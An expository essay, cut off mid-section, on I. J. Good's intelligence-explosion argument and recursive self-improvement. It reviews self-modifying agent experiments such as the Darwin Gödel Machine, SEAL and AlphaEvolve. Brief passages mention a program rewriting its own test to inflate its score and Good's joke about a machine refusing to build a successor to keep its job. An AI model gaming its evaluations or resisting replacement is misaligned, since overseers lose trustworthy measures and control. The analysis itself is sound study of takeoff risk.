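# The intelligence-explosion argument: plasticity, processing speed and the self-improvement threshold

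## What the intelligence-explosion argument says

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design ever more capable successors and soon far surpass human ability. The argument for it dates from the late 1950s or earlier, and for decades it was discussed mostly by philosophers, futurists and novelists. AI companies are now starting to pursue the idea as an engineering project. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, attributes the change to the leading AI systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and research, and to how long they can work coherently.

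### Good's argument

The statement that later authors usually quote is one paragraph from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His reasoning from there is short:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. A machine that is better than its designers at intellectual activities can design a better machine than they did.
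3. The better machine stands in the same position towards its own successor, so the step repeats.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Hardly anyone would dispute that design is intellectual work, but the claim that a better designer can design something more intelligent than itself needs some argument. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied it in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people built the first superhuman machine. Since it is better at design than they are, it can design a machine more intelligent than the best one they can design. People designed the first machine, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. Good left the repetition of this step largely implicit,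 as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, though he came close to stating it when he wrote in his introduction that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

Chalmers also divided the argument into stages. AI of at least average human intelligence comes first, then "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, then "AI++", which is as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. Good's reasoning supports only the last step, so Chalmers needed separate arguments for expecting the first superhuman machine, including one from the possibility of emulating a brain. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but its failure has little bearing on whether the loop would run once such a machine existed.

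If all three premises are true, they imply a sequence in which each machine is better than the one before. An explosion is a much stronger conclusion. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, the second 110, the third 115 and the fourth 117.5, with every gain half the size of the last, then every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none ever reaches 120.

### Four unstated assumptions

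A round is one pass through the loop, beginning with an AI system working on improvements and ending with a better system that can do the same. Good's argument requires four conditions for a rising sequence to become an explosion. The system's design must be open to change, each round must yield enough improvement, the rounds must not get slower, and nothing else the work consumes can run out. Good mentioned some of these conditions in passing but defended none of them at length.

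In his paper, Good introduces changes to the machine itself through a joke about a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until it was beyond recognition. He therefore considered two routes, a newly designed successor and a machine that alters itself, and assumed that both were open. "Plasticity" is a convenient label for the property this assumption concerns, which is how far, how easily and how reliably a system's own design can change. The usual term in writing about AI is "self-modification". Neuroscientists use "plasticity" for the brain's capacity to change with experience, which is a weaker idea, since a brain does not redesign itself by learning.

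Good guessed that the first step above human-level intelligence would be cheap. He wrote that it would be uneconomical to build a machine with only ordinary human intellect, but that if someone could do it, then at double the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. But the explosion also depends on all the steps after that one. Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" happen, whereas *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents models in which it may not happen if ideas become harder to find, so that each advance takes more research than the last.

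Good's remarks on speed do not settle how long a round of designing, building and testing a successor would take. He expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does, but he used the figure to discuss whether an ultraintelligent machine would need to carry out a vast number of operations in parallel. A system that thinks a million times faster than a person may still have to wait for a factory to deliver the chips for its successor.

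He was more careful about money, at least for the first machine. He estimated that at ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes" (his joking unit, worth about £100 million). He gave no such budget for the later machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the argument could fail here too, since a feedback loop can hit a bottleneck. Chalmers dealt with part of the problem by adding "absent defeaters" to his premises. A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or a ban. He admitted that a shortage of resources is hard to classify, because it can be seen either as an obstacle to using a capacity or as a sign that the capacity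 was never there.

The four assumptions can fail separately, and the failures would look different. If designs are hard to change, the loop barely starts. If yields shrink fast enough, capability levels off, as in the series that never reaches 120. If only the rounds get longer, improvement continues but may slow from year to year. If some other input is scarce, the loop moves only as fast as people or machines can supply more of it. An objection can therefore refute one assumption without affecting the other three, and a defender who establishes only one has not shown that an explosion would follow.

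### Recursive self-improvement

The repeated step is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process of improvement feeds back into itself. A program rewriting its own code alone, which the term misleadingly suggests, is only one possible arrangement. The paper describes three ways the feedback can occur. AI systems can write better code and designs for the next generation, they can improve the data, or many of them can divide the labour and specialise. People may also be part of the loop, which in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) can run through a whole research operation made up of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers.

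Authors disagree about what counts as an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes cases in which AI only multiplies the speed of progress, or in which the gains soon fizzle out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the idea since the 1990s, defines the term more narrowly. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), his definition requires the improvement to increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at ordinary tasks. A chess program that learns by playing against itself would not qualify, because it gets better at chess but not at designing chess programs.

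On the broad view, RSI is any technology that contributes to its own improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that this includes almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. A blacksmith's hammer, for example, helps to make better hammers. The paper therefore sets the term aside and studies "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute (the computing power used to train AI systems) or other outside inputs.

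Still, the broad meaning is somewhat useful because it lets us say that RSI is already happening to some degree and then ask whether it matters much. These two questions are easy to confuse. A company whose AI systems do more of the research this year than last has shown increasing participation, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly argues that this alone does not demonstrate a sustained loop. The improvements from one round must also increase what the next round can achieve.

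Chalmers treats a speed explosion as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, for which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued in 1985, AI systems design faster processors, run on them and finish the next design sooner, though their thinking need not get any better. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge illustrated the difference in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of it would add up to any human insight.

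### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has at least three meanings, which Yudkowsky distinguished in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Discussions of the intelligence explosion often treat the two terms as synonyms.

Vinge describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". People cannot predict what happens after minds greater than their own arrive, because they would have to be at least as intelligent as such a mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level.

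Yudkowsky associates a second meaning, accelerating change, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. On this view, each advance in technology helps produce the next, so progress speeds up along smooth, typically exponential curves. These curves allow fairly precise forecasts of when new technologies will arrive, and superhuman AI is one more of those technologies.

The remaining meaning is Good's: a runaway feedback loop, in which intelligence produces the technology that produces more intelligence.

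The three ideas support one another in their modest forms, but Yudkowsky argued that their strong forms conflict. For example, extending Moore's law, the regular doubling that computer hardware has followed for decades, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can forecast anything beyond that arrival. It also contradicts the strong version of the feedback loop, in which progress leaves the old curve as soon as machines take over the work. So a long, smooth exponential in computing power supports the accelerating-change view but does not show whether a feedback loop would run away.

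Real authors don't fit this scheme neatly. Vinge also described an "intellectual runaway" as the essence of the singularity, which partly aligns him with Good. Several of his routes to superhuman intelligence, such as large computer networks that "wake up" and close links between computers and brains, do not start with an AI system that designs a better one.

"Singularity" also has a mathematical sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity within a finite time. Chalmers thinks physics rules this out if taken literally, since finite energy would set a limit, and he uses the word for Good's feedback loop, with or without the infinity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reserves "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case, so someone who denies that there will be an explosion in that sense can still expect AI progress to speed up for years. Good's argument is about the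 feedback loop and doesn't depend on infinite growth, a smooth curve or an unpredictable future.

### Two senses of "threshold"

Nearly every version of the argument has a threshold past which the process continues on its own. Authors use the term in two senses.

One is the level of ability at which AI can do most of its own improvement. Good (1959) described it before his famous paper, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture to researchers at IBM. He said that once somebody designs a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it can go to work on an even better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. He also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He favoured work on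 simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His view that machines would not be useful until near this threshold has aged badly, since the abilities that Conitzer lists are already useful, while *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* judges a highly autonomous improvement loop to be still uncertain.

The other sense of "threshold" concerns how many further improvements each improvement triggers. In Yudkowsky's 2007 post, the loop takes off when the average exceeds one improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 0.8 of another, the cascade dies away after adding up to five times the original improvement (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). At 1.1 the sum has no limit, and the twenty-fifth further round alone adds more than ten times the original improvement. *Recursive Criticality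 of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar quantity, a "recursive reproduction number" for AI research, and places the onset of self-amplifying improvement at a stability boundary instead of at any particular level of intelligence.

Counting improvements per round ignores how long each round takes. If each round brings 1.1 times as much improvement as the one before but takes twice as long, the rate of progress falls by 45 per cent from one round to the next, which is not an explosion. The self-improvement threshold is therefore best defined per unit of time, as the point at which one round yields enough to make the next at least as productive per month.

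The two senses are connected, because more able systems get more out of each round. Good's "critical size" recalls the nuclear case, in which a lump of uranium has to be large enough for a chain reaction, and size matters there only because it affects how many neutrons go on to split another atom. But AI systems might do all of the research and still stay below the yield threshold, if the remaining improvements were hard enough to find. Automation would then give progress one large push, after which it would slow down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that some authors have treated full automation of AI research as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration, but its own models do not support that view. A loop could also in principle sustain itself while a fixed staff of researchers went on doing part of the work, because the paper's definition rules out growth in the human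 workforce but allows a fixed one.

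## What an AI system can change about itself

Good's loop cannot start unless AI systems can change how AI systems work. Yudkowsky called a program designed for this a "seed AI". It can improve its own intelligence by altering its architecture, not only by learning new facts. The idea resembles a proposal by Alan Turing, who guessed in 1950 that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an intelligent program by hand. J. Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) describes Turing's quicker method, which was to program the mind of a child and then educate it. Unlike a seed AI, the child program would keep the learning machinery its programmers gave it.

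### Why software is easier to change than a brain

An AI system is software, so people or the system itself can copy it, edit the copy, test the copy against the original and go back to the original if the copy is worse. A surgeon trying to improve a brain would have only that brain to work on and no way to undo a mistake. In a 2012 paper, Kaj Sotala lists self-editing and copying among the advantages of digital minds.

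Copying matters because it lets someone discard harmful changes without losing the original. If 99 out of 100 changes do harm, someone who can only alter the original will soon ruin it. With copies, they can try all 100 and keep the one that works, losing only computing time.

Being able to edit a program is not enough, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that self-modifying code, which alters its own instructions while it runs, has a long history in computer science. Programmers used it as an alternative to ordinary branching statements, and no intelligence explosion followed. The difficulty lies in finding changes that help and in checking that they do, and it varies with the part of the system. A present-day AI system has at least five layers. Roughly from the easiest to change to the hardest, they are:

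- the scaffold (or harness), which is the ordinary program code, prompts and tools around a language model
- the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model that training adjusts
- the training data and training method that produce the weights
- the architecture, meaning how the network's parts connect, which designers settle before training begins
- the chips on which everything runs

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists feedback loops through nearly all of these, from an AI system that modifies its own harness to one that develops tools for making faster chips.

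### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the purest version of a self-rewriting program, the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with a formal description of its own code, its surroundings and the utility it should maximise. One part works on whatever task the machine has, while another searches for a proof that some rewrite of the code would raise the expected utility. The machine makes a rewrite only when it has such a proof. Since the proof searcher is part of the code, the machine may rewrite that too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Schmidhuber with the first concept of a fully self-referential solver, but notes that nobody had a feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents arrived.

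Requiring proof keeps the machine from replacing a good design with a bad one, but it is also why the scheme never became practical. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coding program that gets an additional tool for running tests. Whether this seemingly helpful tool improves the program depends on the task and on how the underlying language model learned to work, and a tool that suits one set-up may hinder the model in another. They conclude that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can in practice prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial.

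The alternative to proving that a change will help is to make it and measure what happens, which is how biological evolution works. A test is much weaker than a proof because it covers only the tasks it includes, and it can miss a change that helps now but causes trouble ten changes later. Trial and error can also get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse, even though a very different design would be much better.

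### The scaffold

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) to improve a coding agent, which is a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. The initial agent had two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic.

Each of the DGM's 80 iterations produces one new agent. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature it lacks and adds it to its own code. The new agent then attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt 200 in total. Any agent that can still edit a codebase joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

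After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, up from 20.0 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The successful changes were ones a sensible engineer would make. The agent learned to view a file by lines instead of all at once, to replace a single piece of text instead of the whole file, and to have a model choose the best of several attempts at a task.

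Two control runs are more informative than the scores. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never modified others. Scores rose early and then levelled off, which suggests that some of the DGM's later progress came from agents that had become better at modifying agents. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, and one bad modification then made all the later ones harder. With the archive, the winning agent's lineage recovered from two dips, at iterations 4 and 56.

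The model's weights, the benchmark, the archive and the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a deliberately simple agent, so part of the 30-point gain probably came from letting the model use abilities it already had. Their transfer test supports this. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0 per cent in the original scaffold, no better than its predecessor, but 59.5 per cent in the evolved one. A bad scaffold can thus prevent a model from using most of its abilities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that once the scaffold is good, the model limits performance.

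The DGM also relies on the assumption that an agent that does well on coding tests is good at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search with a measure of a "clade", an agent together with its descendants. This measure is closer to what the intelligence-explosion argument depends on, because an agent with a mediocre coding score may still have excellent descendants.

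Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, challenged the same assumption in a different way. In the DGM, a hand-written procedure converts test results into instructions for what the agent should improve, and the agent cannot change that procedure. This suits coding, where the tests measure the same skill that self-modification requires, but it would not suit poetry, because writing better poems does not make an agent better at editing its own code. A "hyperagent" combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes modifications in one editable program, so it can rewrite both.

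Over five runs in each setting, the median results were:

| Task | First agent | DGM as written for coding | DGM adapted by hand | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Designing rewards for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.0 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored zero in paper review only because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Guessing would get about half right if acceptances and rejections were equally common, so the real improvement is much smaller than 71 points. The advantage over the hand-adapted DGM is also not statistically significant. On coding, hyperagents scored 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, slightly less than the original DGM. The main benefit of an editable improvement procedure is that nobody has to adapt it by hand to each new subject.

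A further experiment tested whether the ability to improve had itself improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics, froze the part that proposes modifications, and gave it a new subject, grading solutions to mathematics-olympiad problems. The original version of that part had a median gain of zero after 50 attempts. The evolved version produced substantially better graders, and nearly all of the benefit came from the modifying part rather than the part that did the tasks. Its additions included a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance. This is small-scale evidence for the step that Yudkowsky's definition requires, an increase in the capacity to improve. However, the language models, the evaluation and the choice of parents remained frozen, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

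### The weights

Changing the weights goes deeper, since they hold most of what a model knows and can do. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which the model changes its weights indirectly by writing its own training material, since nobody edits weights the way a programmer edits a line of code. This material, called a "self-edit", consists of training examples and sometimes settings such as the learning rate, which determines how strongly each example changes the weights. An ordinary training step applies the self-edit, and a test then shows whether the changed model does better. In an outer loop, the model trains on the self-edits that worked, so it gradually gets better at writing them.

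In one experiment, a model with about 7 billion weights answered questions about short passages without seeing them. It got 32.7 per cent right before any training, 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone, and 39.7 per cent after also training on implications of the passage that it had written itself. Two rounds of the outer loop raised this to 47.0 per cent, just above the 46.3 per cent that the same model reached with training material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds produced smaller and smaller gains.

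The other experiment used abstract visual puzzles and a model with 1 billion weights. The model chose from a menu how to transform the examples and which settings to use when training on them. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5 per cent), against 20 per cent for the same model without the outer loop. The attempts covered eight puzzles that the researchers had picked because a good configuration was known to solve them. The best human-designed configuration solved all eight.

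*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold, but that in SEAL it only supplies data and settings to a fixed update rule. People also supplied the questions that determined whether an edit had worked. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds, even for these small models, because the system has to retrain the model before testing it.

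### Training methods and architecture

Testing a change to the training method or the architecture means training a model with it. This is so expensive for large models that researchers usually experiment on small ones and hope the results carry over. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an AI coding agent do this work for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made a small language model train faster. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, whose training time fell by 11 per cent. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, a newsletter article, reports that the time this model needed to match the quality of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

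In the procedure Karpathy calls "autoresearch", an agent edits the training program, runs it and checks a single number, which measures how well the resulting model predicts text that it has not trained on. The agent keeps the change if the number improves and undoes it otherwise.

Garry's List, an investor's website, reproduces the record of another run, in which 15 of 83 experiments led to a lasting change. The agent halved the amount of text per training step, altered several learning rates and adjusted how much of the preceding text some parts of the network use. These are mostly changes to settings, with a few small changes to the architecture, and none is a new kind of network. With hundreds of attempts judged by a single number, some apparent improvements are bound to be luck, so the result on the larger model is the best reason to think that the 20 changes together made a real improvement.

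The agent could edit the training program but not the file that prepares the data, and a person wrote the instructions that guided the research. A more serious gap between this and Good's argument is that the agent ran on one language model and improved another, so the same agent ran the first experiment and the 700th. For the agent itself to improve, someone would have to use the discoveries to train the next model behind it, and the discoveries would have to keep working at a vastly greater scale.

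The same procedure works on software unrelated to AI. Simon Willison, a programmer, describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, used a variant to speed up a program that parses templates. About 120 experiments led to 93 recorded code changes. The program had a test suite and a speed benchmark, so the agent could check every change automatically.

### Chips and the code that runs on them

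Google has come closer to having an AI system improve itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further proposals. The system sped up a routine for multiplying large matrices that Google uses to train Gemini. The routine became 23 per cent faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

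The difference between these two figures implies that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5 per cent. An AI system can greatly improve one component and hardly speed up the whole, and further speedups then have to come from other components.

AlphaEvolve has also changed hardware. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). After checks confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, Google built the change into an upcoming chip. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since become a regular tool in designing the next TPUs. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing a cache (fast temporary storage) in two days, while similar work used to take people months. A chip improvement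 has a wider effect than any of the other changes because it benefits every model that runs on the chip, but only after the chips are manufactured. These are a company's claims about its own product, and neither announcement estimates how much all the changes together have accelerated Gemini's development.

AlphaEvolve does not retrain the models that make the proposals. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that the search relies on abilities the models already have. A person also has to prepare each problem. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), that means writing instructions and supplying a first program and the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) also notes that the user typically provides the evaluator.

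People chose the measure of success in the DGM, SEAL and Karpathy's loop. It makes sense to keep the measure out of the system's reach, because a program that can rewrite its own test can raise its score by making the test easier. But a fixed test restricts the loop to improving whatever the test measures. Coding speed and prediction error are easy to score, but it is much harder to write an automatic test for whether a new research direction is worth two years of work.

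### Weights that nobody can read

A language model's weights contain most of an AI system's ability, but they are also the part that is hardest for the system to understand. Programmers usually read a program before they try to improve it, which a model cannot do with its own weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues mention that it is infeasible to put a model's weights into its own context (the text it can take into account at one time). Even if it were feasible, the model would see billions of numbers with no explanation of what any of them does.

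An AI system can improve a model without understanding its weights. Evolution produced brains without understanding them, and SEAL improved a model's answers without examining its weights. The code that produces the weights is also readable. In Karpathy's set-up, the model and its training procedure fit into about 630 lines. An AI system can improve that code and use it to train new weights, much as human researchers do, since they cannot read the weights either. Zweiger and colleagues note that researchers have also had some success in locating the weights behind individual facts. However, changing a fact is very different from changing how well a model reasons.

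I think the replies succeed against the claim that opaque weights make self-improvement impossible. But opacity still makes each improvement more expensive, because anyone who doesn't understand a system has to pay for training runs to rule out bad ideas, most of which they could otherwise have rejected without trying them. The scaffold may not stay readable either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code increasingly complex and hard to interpret.

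### Networks that stop learning

Repeated changes to the same weights cause two problems. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL for this by giving it one passage after another, with a new self-edit for each. Its performance on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse completely, even though they had not included anything to prevent forgetting.

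The other problem is more worrying for a system that must keep improving. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that networks trained by standard methods on a long series of tasks slowly lose the ability to learn new ones, until they learn no better than a shallow network. They called this "loss of plasticity", using the word as neuroscientists do. It is a problem even when the network doesn't need to remember the earlier tasks.

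Dohare and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to keep resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values. Networks trained this way went on learning. But the experiments used image recognition and simulated control tasks, so they do not show that the method would be enough for a large language model that rewrites itself for years.

A simpler answer is to start again. A developer can go back to an earlier copy of the weights, or train a new network from random ones, and carry over the code, the data and the knowledge of what worked, none of which wears out. SEAL can also save up its edits for a single training run. When Zweiger and colleagues did this with 200 passages, the model still answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Loss of plasticity is thus a serious obstacle for a single network meant to learn continuously, but much less of one for a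 series of newly trained successors. The drawback of starting again is the time each new training run takes.

### Hall's universality question

A system might be free to change every part of itself and still be unable to find an improvement. Hall asked whether there is a level of ability at which a learning program can improve itself without limit. He called this "universality", by analogy with the universal computer, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can. People might build human-level AI without reaching universality, because that AI could presumably build another of the same level, and so on forever, without any of them being more capable. Hall also distinguished universality from speed, because a faster machine reaches the same ceiling sooner.

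He took the case against universality seriously. Many animals learn, but a chimpanzee will never create a chimpanzee-level AI, however long it tries. Attempts to build self-improving programs had failed for fifty years. The best known were AM and Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's programs for discovering new concepts and rules of thumb, which appeared to work well and then stopped making progress. A more theoretical argument concerns inductive bias, the built-in preference for some patterns over others that every learner needs. A strong bias speeds up learning but limits what can be learned, while a weak one makes learning too slow for sizable problems, so perhaps no usable learner can be fully general.

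Several of Hall's arguments on the other side are only suggestive. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, can find any regularity in any data. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing seems to prevent ever better approximations. Evolution, a more concrete example, searches and builds on what it finds, as Eurisko did, yet it did not stall at single-celled life.

Hall found an argument about the scientific community most compelling. An individual scientist has a limited memory, grows old and may become attached to a wrong idea. The community has none of these limits, or at least nobody has found an upper bound on what it can learn, and one member's bias may be right where another's is wrong. Hall concluded that if people can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them, so universality requires no more than human-level ability.

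This is a good argument, but Hall moves too quickly from "no bound has appeared" to "the universality hypothesis is true". Human science has had a few centuries and a growing supply of new people. Also, a community corrects its members' mistakes only if they make different ones, and a thousand copies of one model might all be wrong in the same way. The DGM control runs give some support to this, since the system did worse when it kept a single line of agents instead of a varied archive. But 80 iterations are far too few to show whether a ceiling exists, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether the system would keep improving in a longer run.

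Hall thought that a takeoff would be slower than others had imagined, because it would first require a whole community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. He also reassured readers that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", since automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. That forecast now looks backwards, because programming is among the things AI systems do best, and the DGM and Karpathy's loop apply that skill to AI itself.

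## How much each round of improvement must yield

Even if Hall is right that an AI system can go on finding improvements without limit, it may improve more and more slowly if each improvement does too little to help with the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as the main open question about Good's argument. He called it the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a system gains by using its thinking to develop faster computers or better algorithms.

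### Yudkowsky's three scenarios

Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, this time using the first man-made one, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The threshold is again k = 1, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Fermi took his pile of uranium to k = 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

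The reaction grew so slowly because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached k = 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, because each round would have had the same yield but taken much less time. Yudkowsky added that he was not arguing by analogy. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict which layer of bricks would take the pile past the threshold, but nobody understands AI research that well.

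He sketched three possibilities. In one, an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each further step, so w units of work might improve the system by only log(w). Reinvesting the gain then achieves almost nothing. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3. Adding those 3 units to the original 1,000 raises the next gain only to 3.0013, and later rounds hardly change it.

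In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting what it produces. AI would gradually speed up this growth. Yudkowsky attributed this view to the economist Robin Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1. Yudkowsky argues for this case from evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. He adds that people achieved all their economic growth with essentially the same brains, while an AI system could use its gains to improve its own thinking.

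None of this evidence is decisive, and Yudkowsky's own list of relevant facts is mixed. Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and seem to get far more than four times the benefit from it. But the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, and he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that there is no single law of returns, so forecasters have to model what causes progress instead of picking a favourite historical curve and projecting it onto AI.

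Computer chips improved exponentially for decades, although the brains of the engineers designing them did not get any faster. Yudkowsky argued that if chips got harder to improve so quickly that no explosion could occur, the same difficulty should already have slowed those engineers down. To prevent an explosion, the difficulty would have to rise sharply just when AI systems took over the work, and he saw no reason to expect such a coincidence.

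The argument's weak point is that the engineers' numbers and budgets grew, even though their brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky mentions that Intel invested exponentially more in each generation of processors. If exponential progress takes exponentially growing effort, we need to know whether progress or effort grew faster before we can infer much about a loop that has to generate its own effort.

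### Felten's chess example

The computer scientist Edward Felten thought the returns might be much too low. In a January 2018 blog post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he first rejected a literal singularity because hardly anything in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially, meaning at a percentage rate that keeps rising. The human population is a partial exception. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size over the last million years.

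Felten makes a better argument in his next post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess players measure skill by Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 per cent of the available points. The ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Perhaps designing machines is like chess, and exponential gains in the designer's intelligence bring only linear gains in the quality of its designs.

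Felten supposed that intelligence increases at a rate proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Over a time T, intelligence then grows roughly like T log(T), barely faster than linearly. With base-10 logarithms, if a machine with an intelligence of 10 gains one point per year, a machine with an intelligence of 1,000 gains only three, so annual growth falls from 10 per cent at the lower level to 0.3 per cent at the higher one.

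The logarithm here applies to the number of points gained per year, so growth hardly accelerates. If the logarithm applied to the percentage growth rate, which sounds like almost the same assumption, the equation would be dA/dt = A log(A). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this equation gives doubly exponential growth, which overtakes every exponential.

Readers objected that Elo is a logarithmic scale, and that exponentiating the ratings gives an equally valid scale on which the same programs improved exponentially. In a further post for Princeton CITP, Felten accepted the mathematics but replied that Elo is the more natural measure of skill. He argued that chess officials chose it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and that the US Chess Federation divides players into classes of equal width on it. He also pointed out that chess programs would soon stop improving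 on either scale, because perfect play corresponds to a rating of about 3600 and the best programs were already at 3400 to 3500.

Felten's reply is reasonable about chess, but neither scale measures how much faster research goes when a better system does it, and the loop depends on that. Elo ratings can rise in a straight line while gains of another kind are enormous. According to Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while running on about a fifth as many operations per second. Felten was right that Good's "unquestionably" needs a defence and that the burden of proof falls on those who predict an explosion, but the chess graph alone doesn't show that the returns are low.

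### The standard growth model

Economists avoid choosing a scale of intelligence by letting A stand for efficiency, the amount of research AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

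The left side is the rate at which A increases, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The other two symbols describe the obstacles:

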